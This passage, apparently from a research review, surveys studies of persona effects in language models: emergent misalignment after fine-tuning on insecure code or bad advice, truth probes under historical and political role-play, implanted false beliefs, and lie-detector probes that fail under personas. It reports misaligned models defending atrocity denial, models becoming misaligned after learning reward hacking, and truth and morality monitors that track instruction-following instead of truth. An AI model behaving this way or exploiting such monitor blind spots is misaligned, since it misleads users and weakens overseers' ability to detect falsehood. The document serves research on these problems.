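A persona direction may matter only under some kinds of training. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5 32B on insecure code. When they adjusted only a small set of added weights, 3.4% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they adjusted all the weights. They argue that the persona is a shortcut for reducing errors on the training data, and that a model with more capacity to learn the narrow task doesn't need it. Steering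 against the persona direction while training all the weights on bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 19% to 28%, and from about 24% to 50% in the 7B model.

### Explanations without a villain

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from training data. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured how far the original model's activation was from its average activation on the training prompts. Prompts closer to the training data got more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model, which probably makes the relationship look stronger than it would be for single prompts.

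Two of their other results are harder to explain with the persona account. If all bad training brought out the same character, it should change activations in a similar direction. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. In addition, models prompted to be evil showed no link between distance and harmfulness. These results count against a single evil persona that takes over completely. They count less against the mixture of features that Wang and colleagues found, since insecure code also gave the most unusual profile in that study.

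*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes another explanation, that harmful fine-tuning weakens a model's ability to tell characters apart. When its misaligned models filled in questionnaires in character, they chose extreme ratings more often and answered less consistently when playing the same role. The paper presents this weakening as one aspect of emergent misalignment, so it could occur alongside a shift towards a harmful character.

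Misaligned models don't always describe themselves as misaligned. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. Among the resulting models that behaved harmfully, some said they were misaligned and others identified as aligned AI systems. The persona account can explain the second group as playing a dishonest character, but it becomes harder to test if it can fit both patterns.

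### How far a trained behaviour spreads

A model that has inferred a character should show the character's behaviour outside the subject it was trained on, and the amount should be predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often models gave unsafe or flattering answers on the training subject (p_in) and on other subjects (p_out). When training could change every layer, the two rates roughly followed

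Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate to a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With invented values of α = −1 and β = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would do so on 16% of questions about home repairs. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the other would rise to 31%.

For each pair of subjects, five models from different families fell close to one line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along that line, so it reduced the spread only by weakening the original lesson. In all ten pairs, training only three late layers gave a flatter line for unsafe answers than training only three early ones. The choice of layers made little difference for flattery.

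How far a behaviour spreads also depends on which persona receives the training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins, under 15 system prompts. They measured how narrow each behaviour was by subtracting its average rate under other prompts from its rate under the training prompt. Behaviours were narrower when the training prompt's activations were further from those of the default persona, with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama.

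Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance directly. Before teaching a behaviour under a "playful" prompt, they trained the model to respond to that prompt as it would by default. Narrowness then fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points for flattery and from 18.5 to about zero for cheating on coding tests. Making the playful persona resemble an angel or an amnesiac instead had a smaller effect. Insecure-code training is normally done on the default Assistant, so on this account its effects should spread widely. But prompts with similar activations may share much of their processing whether or not it represents a character, and Li and colleagues' distance result could have the same explanation.

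## Whether a model playing a historical figure treats the figure's beliefs as true

A model playing Charles Darwin will say that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a medium that 19th-century physicists believed filled all of space. Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether the model also represents such claims as true or only says them because Darwin would.

Historical figures suit this question because scientists have since disproved some of their beliefs. A researcher can therefore list claims that the figure accepted but that the model should have learned are false, which would be much harder to do for a fictional character such as Voldemort.

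### Falsehoods that Darwin accepted and rejected

The study sorts statements by whether they are true today and whether the figure would have accepted them. For Darwin, examples include:

| | Darwin would accept | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison is between falsehoods Darwin accepted and falsehoods he did not. A model with knowledge of modern science should represent both as false. If playing Darwin makes all false statements look truer, the role has some general effect on the model's activations. If it does so only for the falsehoods Darwin accepted, the change is related to his beliefs.

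Sturgeon and colleagues used 15 personas. Ten were named people, including Herodotus, Ibn al-Haytham, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were types of person from a particular era, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements in each category for each persona. The two sets of falsehoods cover similar topics, but the match is loose because Claude was also told to invent historical events for the rejected set. The researchers mainly studied Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the work on Qwen 3 8B.

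### From a system prompt to character training

The researchers gave the models these personas in four ways:

- **System prompt:** a description of the character's era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge.
- **Facts in context:** up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, the method Berczi and colleagues used with Hitler.
- **Fine-tuning:** 300 questions with replies that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in character.
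- **Open Character Training:** a longer process meant to change the model's default personality.

A judge model found that Llama identified as the character 100% of the time with the system prompt and 98% after fine-tuning. With 32 facts in context, the average was only 50%, because Llama often recognised famous people but never recognised some obscure ones. Weak effects with this method may therefore mean only that Llama hadn't adopted the persona.

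Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, developed the fourth method to give an assistant a lasting character. It has three stages:

1. Researchers write a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements describing the character.
2. A larger model answers a set of prompts while following the constitution, and the model in training answers the same prompts without it. Direct preference optimisation, a training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers, then makes the in-character answers more likely.
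3. The trained model writes 10,000 reflections on itself, such as an encyclopedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. Researchers then fine-tune it on this text.

Maiya and colleagues applied the method to three small models and 11 personalities, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones. They then told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. On average, a classifier still recognised a trained personality more reliably than one produced by a system prompt or steering. In another test, the original model gave the first answer in a conversation and the trained model gave the second. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) was 0.95 after the full training and 0.79 without the third stage.

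A model that stays sarcastic has a stable manner, but this shows little about its beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues used the method to train models to play historical figures, whose beliefs they could test.

They compared these characters with models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Those models weren't playing a historical figure, so the researchers tested them on 13 other categories of statements, ranging from Holocaust denial to simple facts about geography. Each category had 200 pairs of true and false statements.

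### Measuring truth on a scale from 0 to 1

A truth probe's raw scores for true and false statements vary between models and layers, so a change of 1 can be large in one model and small in another. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore converted each raw score s to a common scale:

calibrated score = (s − s_false) / (s_true − s_false)

Here s_false and s_true are the average scores of the false and true statements in a reference set. The average false statement is at 0 and the average true one is at 1.

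Suppose, with invented numbers, that false statements average −3 and true ones average 2. If the aether claim has a raw score of −2.5 before training, its calibrated score is 0.5/5 = 0.10. If training the model to be Darwin raises the raw score to −1.9, the calibrated score becomes 1.1/5 = 0.22. The calibrated score rises by 0.12, about an eighth of the distance from false to true, and the claim is still much closer to the false statements.

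The table shows the main results for Llama. The first two rows cover falsehoods the historical figures believed. The third covers "historical-evil" statements, which deny atrocities or praise the people responsible for them. The percentages for emergent misalignment come from the study's wider set of false statements.

| Training | Probe shift | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
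|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 replies | +0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play changes what a model says but barely changes what it represents as true. In their view, emergent misalignment changes the model's worldview, and character training falls between the two.

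The probe shifts support that order, but they exaggerate the gap between character training and emergent misalignment because the +0.124 figure comes from layer 30 and the +0.28 figure from layer 56. At layer 56, character training produced a shift of +0.201 relative to the rejected falsehoods, while fine-tuning produced −0.029.

The +0.28 is also an average over only the two categories that moved most. Across all 13 categories, the average shift in Llama was about +0.11, and false statements about ordinary facts moved by only 0.01. The same two categories moved most in all three misaligned models, so their ranking is probably not due to chance. But the result is better evidence of a change in how the models represent certain harmful claims than of a general confusion about truth.

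The amount of training doesn't explain the difference. The researchers trained Llama on 7,049 replies in the voice of Ada Lovelace, the same number of examples as in the bad medical advice data. The probe shift was +0.17 for the Lovelace model and +0.44 for a misaligned model trained with the same settings. The Lovelace model defended its false claims 3% of the time, compared with 46% for the misaligned model. This comparison used only one character.

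### What the models did when challenged

To test a model's commitment to a false claim, the researchers had a user reply, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge model classified the answer as defending, withdrawing or softening the claim. In a separate test, the user asked a question whose answer should depend on whether the claim was true.

When challenged about the aether, the fine-tuned Darwin said he was no physicist and shouldn't have spoken with such certainty. The model withdrew the claim without leaving the role, so it hadn't gone back to being the Assistant.

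The real Darwin might have said much the same. The prompt used to write the training replies described him as modest and willing to admit uncertainty, and about half of the accepted falsehoods were general beliefs of the period, not ones from his own field. But modesty alone can't explain why fine-tuned models defended 65% of the true claims their characters accepted, 14% of the accepted falsehoods and 0.5% of the rejected falsehoods. The model's knowledge of modern science therefore seems to affect which of its character's beliefs it defends.

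Character training made the models more likely to defend their characters' beliefs. Llama defended 62% of accepted falsehoods but 13.5% of rejected ones. It was also 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original model to deny modern truths that its character would have rejected. Qwen defended 17% of accepted falsehoods after fine-tuning and 42% after character training.

When challenged, the misaligned Llama often just restated its claim. Told that experts disagreed, for example, it repeated that Pol Pot's evacuation of Cambodia's cities was reasonable and had no harmful consequences. It defended 56% of its misaligned falsehoods but only 35% of true statements. Sturgeon and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was committed to those falsehoods and wasn't just refusing to back down.

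This pattern could also come from a character who likes to contradict people, since a model that had come to believe false things would have no obvious reason to be less sure of true ones. The misaligned models also defended false statements in every category at high rates, including statements about ordinary facts, for which the probe reading hardly changed. The researchers describe this as a general rigidity. Their behavioural results are therefore weak evidence that the models believed the claims about atrocities in particular.

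### The protection gap

Sturgeon and colleagues also report a "protection gap", which measures whether role-play treats the two kinds of falsehood differently:

protection gap = change for accepted falsehoods − change for rejected falsehoods

The gap is calculated from raw probe scores. At layer 30 of Llama, a system prompt lowered the average score by 0.91 for accepted falsehoods and by 1.88 for rejected ones, a gap of +0.97. It also lowered the scores of unrelated true statements by 2.38. The gap can be positive even if the score for the aether claim falls, as long as the scores for rejected falsehoods fall further, so a positive gap doesn't mean that the model began to represent the aether as real.

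At layer 56, the gap was +0.46 with 32 facts in context, +0.86 with a system prompt, +0.93 after fine-tuning and +0.56 after character training. These numbers are on a different scale from the shifts in the table above, so +0.93 doesn't mean that a claim moved 93% of the way from false to true. The methods also rank in a different order. Character training produced a smaller gap than a system prompt, even though models defend their claims far more often after it.

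The gap also depends only partly on which person the facts describe. At layer 30 of Llama, 32 facts about the right character produced a gap of +0.88, compared with +0.67 for facts about the study's other characters and about +0.33 for encyclopedia facts unrelated to any of them. Most of the effect could therefore come from including biographical facts about any historical figure in the prompt. In Qwen, only facts about the right character produced a positive average gap.

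### Does the probe measure truth?

If the truth probe partly tracks plausibility, putting Darwin in the prompt could raise the aether claim's score even if the model still represented the claim as false.

Sturgeon and colleagues reply that the truth probe detects more than what the character would say. They trained a second probe to distinguish falsehoods the character accepts from those it rejects, which it did with 95% accuracy. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). When they removed this second direction from the activations of the character-trained models, 61% of the gap in truth-probe scores between the two kinds of falsehood remained in Llama and 78% in Qwen. With no persona, the truth probe also gave the two kinds similar scores. These results make it unlikely that the probe simply mistakes the character's opinions for truth, but removing one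 direction might not remove everything about a statement's plausibility.

Other studies give more reason for caution when the persona comes from a prompt. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that truth probes often respond to context that is irrelevant to whether a statement is true. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that even instructing a model to judge whether statements are true changes the direction that a probe finds.

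In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be a dishonest person, then gave it true and false statements. Probes trained on ordinary statements distinguished the true ones from the false ones little better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.55. The researchers also found that a model has several truth directions, some general and some specific to one kind of statement. Steering along the general one slightly reduced the model's confidence in correct answers. The direction that best detects truth across many subjects may therefore not be what makes the model answer truthfully.

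Another problem is that Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain sentences but used it on models in a chat format. In that format, the probe still separated true from false statements well at layer 56 of Llama, with an AUC of 0.92, but it did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. They say they used layer 56 for this reason. However, several of their results, including the +0.124 for character training and the comparison of different facts in context, come from layer 30 and are therefore less reliable than those from layer 56.

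The truth direction also rotates during training, which complicates the comparison. At layer 56 of Llama, the cosine between the old and new directions was 0.82 after fine-tuning, 0.58 after emergent misalignment and 0.40 after character training. Fitting a new probe to the trained model accounts for this rotation but makes the comparison less direct, because both the probe and the model have changed.

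The researchers therefore tried both the original probe and a new one. For statements denying atrocities, the misaligned Llama showed a shift of +0.48 with the original probe and +0.29 with the new one, so rotation doesn't explain the result. For character training, the shift was only about +0.04 with the original probe but +0.201 with the new one. When the researchers kept the original direction but recalculated the 0 and 1 points for the trained model, the shift rose to +0.39. They conclude that the original calibration caused the low reading. This is reasonable, and all three character-training figures are positive, but the size of the effect is much less certain than for emergent misalignment.

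If the probe measures something that affects behaviour, models should defend statements with higher scores more often. For the fine-tuned personas, the correlation between a statement's score and whether the model defended it was only 0.21. Models defended about 7% of accepted falsehoods that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one above. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the link is weak but note that it appears in 14 of 15 personas. It also remains, with a correlation of 0.15, when they use the change in a statement's score instead of the score itself, so differences in plausibility that existed before training can't fully explain it.

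These scores also come from layer 30, where the probe was unreliable in the chat format. In the misaligned model, there was no such link within categories (a correlation of −0.05). The researchers suggest that the scores varied too little within a category to show one. Still, statement-level evidence is missing for the model whose beliefs they think changed most.

### How deeply models hold implanted beliefs

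The challenge and reasoning tests come from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), who studied false facts rather than personas in *Believe It or Not*. They define the depth of a belief by whether the model uses it in related tasks, continues to hold it under scrutiny and represents it internally like genuine knowledge.

Researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible news events, while others, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic science. The researchers used a convincing system prompt, a direct edit to the weights, and synthetic document fine-tuning. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true, and they used 40,000 of these for each fact.

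One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested whether the model would use this claim by asking it to write smart-oven software and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They challenged the claim by telling the model that its training had included something false, or by having another model argue against the claim for four turns.

Prompted models used the false facts readily but often gave them up under pressure. Models trained on documents defended most of the false facts, except those that contradicted basic knowledge. This agrees with the finding that prompted personas are shallow and that more extensive training can produce deeper ones.

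The probe results are harder to reconcile. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, ordinary truth probes usually classified a prompted falsehood as true and the real fact as false, even though the model abandoned the falsehood when challenged. One possible reason for the difference is that a prompt about cakes is a claim about the world, while "You are Charles Darwin" is a claim about who is speaking. Neither study tested this. In a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, Slocum and colleagues trained probes specifically to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements. Only the most plausible falsehoods implanted with documents escaped detection.

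Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, translated activations in the middle layers into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. When Qwen3 8B had a false fact in its prompt, these words appeared strongly. They then trained the model on documents about thousands of facts, with each document's fact in the prompt. After this training, new false facts in the prompt no longer made these words appear, but the model still gave up those facts more easily than models trained on documents about one fact. So a model that shows no internal sign of rejecting a claim may still fail to defend it.

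Role-play in a long conversation can change truth readings much more than the persona prompts did. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B conversations in which a chatbot came to claim it was conscious or a god. They trained their probe partly on examples where the model had to give the opposite of the right answer, so that the probe wouldn't simply track which answer the model was supposed to give. For questions about the conversation's topic, the readings reversed, and false answers looked true. Readings for basic science questions stayed roughly the same.

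In another conversation, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the truth probe's readings flipped with each speaker. Science fiction stories on similar themes had a much smaller effect. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the flipping to role-play, because a real change of belief wouldn't reverse with every turn. A shift in a truth probe therefore isn't enough to show that a model's beliefs have changed. The case for a lasting change is stronger in emergent misalignment, because fine-tuning changes the weights and the shift appears even when the prompt doesn't assign a role.

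Fine-tuning can make a model misaligned without making it represent false claims as true. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), models trained to state false facts were most misaligned when they still represented the true versions as true. This is consistent with the results on atrocities, because it concerns the facts in the training data, while Sturgeon and colleagues tested claims unrelated to the medical advice.

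A model can also appear to hold a belief when questioned in conversation without that belief affecting what it learns later. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. The documents were supposed to keep the models from becoming broadly misaligned if they later learned to reward hack. The models then described reward hacking favourably, but they still became broadly misaligned when they learned to do it.

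Training on first-person text may have a deeper effect when the belief is about the speaker. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), models trained to see themselves as incapable answered "I don't know" more often. These self-beliefs remained when the researchers removed the system prompt or replaced it with a standard assistant prompt.

Behavioural tests have the opposite weakness to probes, because a model that is only pretending to believe something can pass them. The online essay *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* reports that Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% on four standard tests of belief when told to pretend that a false fact was true. Failing a test is therefore more informative than passing one. If a model playing Darwin drops its claim that the aether exists when first challenged, it probably isn't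 committed to it, but a model that defends the claim could either believe it or be good at staying in character. This makes the evidence that ordinary role-play is shallow more convincing than the evidence that emergent misalignment changes beliefs.

The essay also tried to discourage models from pretending to believe a claim. It used the false claim that bleach is a good sports drink and had users ask whether they could drink it, expecting a model to endorse the claim only if it believed it. No method scored above about 20%, including fine-tuning on 10,000 documents. The fine-tuned model hadn't learned the claim well, so the idea still needs a proper test.

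## How adopting a viewpoint rearranges concepts

People with opposing politics connect ideas differently, and a model that plays them might do the same. Under a liberal persona, for example, its representation of "liberal" might move closer to its representation of "good". A role vector gives each character a single position, and steering usually adds the same vector at every token. Both methods treat a persona as a shift that leaves the model's other concepts unchanged. Politicians are a useful first case for studying how concepts rearrange because political scientists have already measured their views.

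### Reading a politician's ideology

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model writing as a politician represents how liberal or conservative that politician is. They used everyone who served in the US Congress from 2019 to 2021 and the president, 552 politicians in all. Each has a DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from voting records. Scores run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

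Each prompt asked for a statement by a named politician and started the reply with "In 2019, [name] said that". The researchers recorded the output of every attention head in three 7-billion-parameter chat models. For each head, they fitted a linear probe on half of the politicians to predict the score from the head's output, then tested it on the other half. The probes for many heads in the middle layers ranked the politicians well, with correlations of around 0.8 between predicted and actual order.

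| Model | Best single head | Average of the best 32 heads | Same 32 heads on news outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.854 | 0.870 | 0.798 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.764 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.861 | 0.885 | 0.720 |

Probes trained on shuffled scores reached a correlation of only about 0.15. Non-linear probes, which are more flexible, did little or no better than linear ones. But party membership probably accounts for much of the correlation. A probe that separated two parties of equal size perfectly but ranked the members of each at random would already reach 0.75. The heads seem to carry some information about differences within each party, but less than a correlation of 0.85 suggests.

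The prompt contains little besides a name, so a probe could be detecting a stored fact about the politician instead of a viewpoint the model has adopted. The last column of the table is better evidence of a viewpoint. Kim and colleagues had the models begin reports from 400 news outlets and applied the same probes without retraining them. The predictions still agreed well with how politically balanced panels rated each outlet's slant, so the probes had detected something that politicians and news outlets share.

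Adding the directions to the heads' outputs also made the models' essays on nine political issues more liberal or more conservative. The strength of the steering correlated with the essays' slant at 0.607 in Llama, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. Steering the early and middle layers worked, while steering later ones had almost no effect. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, used a similar method to shift models' political answers in five languages.

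*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B's activations. The model read the tweets rather than writing as the politicians. A probe at layer 18 separated the parties with an AUC of 0.945, although the model named the correct party only 64.4% of the time when asked. Pushing the activations along this direction could reverse the model's stance. It continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage or with "a nightmare for taxpayers", depending on which way they were pushed. The steered model also invented quotations and attributed them to real politicians of the matching party.

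A simpler direction, the average Republican activation minus the average Democratic one, had an AUC of only 0.715. Tam infers that partisanship occupies several dimensions. But the successful probe is also a single direction, so unrelated differences between tweets, such as their subject, may instead have made the difference of averages less accurate. Researchers build role and trait vectors from averages too, so those may be less precise than a trained probe.

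### The same words under two personas

So far, a single liberal–conservative direction could explain everything. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, tested whether adopting a viewpoint also changes how other concepts relate to one another. Suppose a persona only added a fixed vector p to every activation. The difference between any two words would then stay the same:

(h_good + p) − (h_bad + p) = h_good − h_bad

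Directions built from such differences would keep the same angles to one another. If the angles change, the persona must be affecting different words differently.

The main experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, had four steps:

1. The researchers used a one-sentence system prompt, either "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or "Respond as an American conservative Republican". For comparison, they also used no system prompt and one that asked for a helpful AI assistant.
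2. They put each of 9,493 common English words into five short prompts, such as one asking what the word means to the model. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, at layer 24 of 32, and averaged the five.
3. They built 33 axes, such as good–bad and soft–hard, each from ten pairs of opposite words. They did this separately for each system prompt.
4. They used cosine similarity to measure where each word falls on each axis and how the axes relate to one another.

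The formula for axis f under system prompt c is

a_{f,c} = (1/10) Σ_j [h_c(pos_j) − h_c(neg_j)]

where pos_j and neg_j are the two words of pair j, such as a word for something good and its opposite.

With no system prompt, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was almost uncorrelated with its position on the good–bad axis (r = 0.02). Under the liberal persona, words nearer to "liberal" were nearer to "good" (r = 0.75), while under the conservative persona, words nearer to "conservative" were (r = 0.79).

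The angles between the axes also changed. In the table, a positive cosine means the first-named ends of the two axes go together.

| Pair of axes | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| liberal–conservative and us–them | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| liberal–conservative and good–bad | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| soft–hard and good–bad | 0.02 | −0.29 |
| soft–hard and strong–weak | −0.26 | −0.55 |
| feminine–masculine and strong–weak | Weakly positive | −0.18 |

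The first two rows are unsurprising for a model told to take a side. The others are more interesting because the prompts mention neither hardness nor gender. The conservative persona links "hard" with "good", while the liberal one doesn't. The liberal persona also links "collective" with "strong" (0.35), but the two are nearly unrelated for the conservative persona. Kozlowski and colleagues note that research on American voters describes similar differences.

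Most relationships between concepts hardly changed. "Lawyer" stayed close to "attorney" under both personas, and kind–cruel stayed close to good–bad. A persona therefore seems to adjust a shared set of concepts instead of replacing it.

These changes appear about halfway through the network and grow stronger in later layers. This fits Xu's experiments on smaller models, in which the combined effect of persona and task was close to the sum of their separate effects in the early layers, but less so in later ones.

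### Agreement with other models and with partisan writing

The researchers repeated the experiment on seven more models from four families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each model and each of the 528 pairs of axes, they subtracted the cosine under the conservative persona from the cosine under the liberal one. These differences had an average correlation of 0.84 between pairs of models, so the models change in much the same way.

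They also compared the changes with real partisan writing. They trained word2vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector based on the words around it, separately on liberal and conservative text, using 69 million tokens per side from news sites, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between these two sets of word vectors had an average correlation of 0.64 with the differences between the personas. A one-sentence prompt shifts a model's concepts in roughly the same direction as training on one side's writing would.

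These correlations may look stronger than they are, for two reasons. The liberal–conservative axis changes by far the most, and the 32 pairs that include it could account for much of both correlations. Repeating the comparison without that axis would show how far the agreement extends to less obvious concepts. The researchers also chose the word2vec settings after trying several.

### Steering one concept and measuring another

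If the new angles affect how the model works, pushing it along one axis should change its judgements on related axes, and by different amounts under each persona. Kozlowski and colleagues tested this by asking the model which pole of an axis, such as "good" or "bad", it associated more with a word. They steered the model along a different axis, such as soft–hard, at the last token of the prompt, with each push equal to a third of the activation's length. They then measured the change in the log odds of the two answers over 1,000 words, for all 1,056 ordered pairs of axes.

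| Cosines used to predict the side effects | Liberal persona | Conservative persona |
|---|---|---|
| From the same persona | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| From the helpful assistant | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| From the opposite persona | 0.44 | 0.57 |

The cosines between a persona's own axes best predicted the side effects of steering, although the opposite persona's cosines did fairly well because the two personas share most relationships. The differences between the personas are a stricter test. When two axes were closer together under the liberal persona than under the conservative one, steering along one usually affected the other more under the liberal persona too (r = 0.69).

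Part of this link may be mechanical, because the intervention is at the token that produces the answer. An axis that points partly towards "good" will make the word "good" more likely there almost automatically. The test shows that the angles affect the model's next word, but an effect from intervening at an earlier token would be better evidence that the model uses them when it reasons.

### Truth and morality probes under a political persona

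Researchers hope to use probes to monitor whether a model is being truthful or intends harm. That requires a probe's direction to keep its meaning when the model adopts a different persona. Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes on uncontroversial examples, without giving the model a persona. For truth, they used claims based on Wikipedia articles, such as the true claim that *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a science fiction film and the false claim that it is a romantic comedy. For morality, they used pairs of acceptable and unacceptable actions, such as telling a supervisor truthfully or falsely that one is sick.

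On new examples of this kind, three types of probe were 94% to 99% accurate for truth and about 99% for morality. Accuracy stayed high under both political personas. The only clear drop was for a truth probe built from sparse autoencoder features, from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

They then applied the same probes to 360 claims and 300 actions on subjects that divide American voters, such as election integrity, climate change and abortion. They used GPT-5-mini to predict which side would endorse each one. With no persona, the main linear probe gave liberal claims a median 86% probability of being true. This rose to 98% under the liberal persona and fell well below 50% under the conservative one. For actions that conservatives tend to endorse, the median probability of being acceptable ranged across the three probes from 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and from 67% to 97%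 under the conservative one.

The personas did not make the model represent everything their side says as true. Many conservative factual claims still looked false under the conservative persona, and the model's answers in that role rarely denied climate change.

A probe trained on the ordinary Assistant could therefore miss a falsehood that the model's current character accepts. But these results don't show that the model represents the claim as true. The probes read the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. With no persona, the model usually agrees with true statements and disagrees with false ones, so a probe trained there could learn to detect whether the model is about to agree, not whether the statement is true. High accuracy on ordinary statements can't rule this out, because neither persona would dispute who made a film or what kind of film it is.

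### When probes follow instructions instead of truth

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found this kind of confusion in many existing probes. They had three models play 15 characters who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The characters' false answers came from the models themselves, and the true answers came from the same models as the default Assistant.

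In the first test, each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it, so a probe could do well by detecting the persona prompt, which always came with a false answer. In the second test, the researchers placed both answers after the same persona prompt. In the third, which used no persona, the instruction was to give a sum such as 7 + 6 in square brackets. The researchers compared "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, with "[11]", which is wrong but in the right format. The table gives AUC in Llama 3.3 70B for four of the nine probes.

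| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Right answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements made by the assistant | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts stated after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| The first kind of data, plus orders to give wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

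An AUC near 0 means that a probe ranks the answers in almost exactly the wrong order. Seven of the eight existing probes did worse than chance on the formatting test, so they partly track whether an answer obeys the prompt. This matters for personas because a model told to play a flat-earther also disobeys its prompt if it says that the Earth is round.

The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its training data include questions where the system prompt contains an instruction to answer incorrectly, but the researchers label each answer by whether it is factually correct. Its perfect score on the formatting test is therefore unsurprising. Its score on the personas, at least 0.900 in all three models, is more informative. It shows that these models still carry information about what is true, even under a persona that denies basic facts.

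Other confusions probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar ones, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues also studied only single replies, but characters can change over a long conversation.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues found that probe readings can reverse when a model follows an instruction, before they found the same reversal when a chatbot role-played a conscious being or a god. They fitted a truth probe to Gemma 3 27B in an empty context, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two wrong answers. The readings of the truth probe reversed, as did those of an ethics probe. They therefore trained their probe for the role-play conversations partly on opposite answers. Von Klinski and colleagues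 later did something similar by adding orders to give wrong answers.

To measure how well the improved probe separated right answers from wrong ones, they used a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

Here φ is the probe's score at the token "Yes" or "No", and the sum runs over all questions q. A negative margin means wrong answers score as truer than right ones overall. In the role-play conversations, the margin turned negative only for questions about the conversation's topic.

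The model's answers changed along with the readings. Before the chatbot called itself a god, it praised the power of chakras, supposed centres of spiritual energy. The model's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general facts was still 95%. Replaying a script written by another model had a similar effect. When the researchers added a final exchange in which the chatbot criticised its earlier replies, the readings moved partway back.

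Model size also seems to matter. The readings also reversed in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, though somewhat less strongly, and hardly changed in the 4-billion-parameter version. The smallest model may be worse at following a long conversation.

The conversation also changed the effect of steering. A vector that made the model answer "yes" more often in an empty context made it answer "yes" less often after the conversation about chakras. After the conversation about consciousness, the vector had much the same effect as in an empty context. A developer who tests a steering vector only in short prompts could therefore get the opposite effect in a longer conversation.

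### Why historical role-play looks different

Sturgeon and colleagues, by contrast, found that playing a historical figure barely changes truth readings. Both studies examine what a model represents as true while it plays someone with other beliefs, but they use different claims, read the activations in different places and score them differently.

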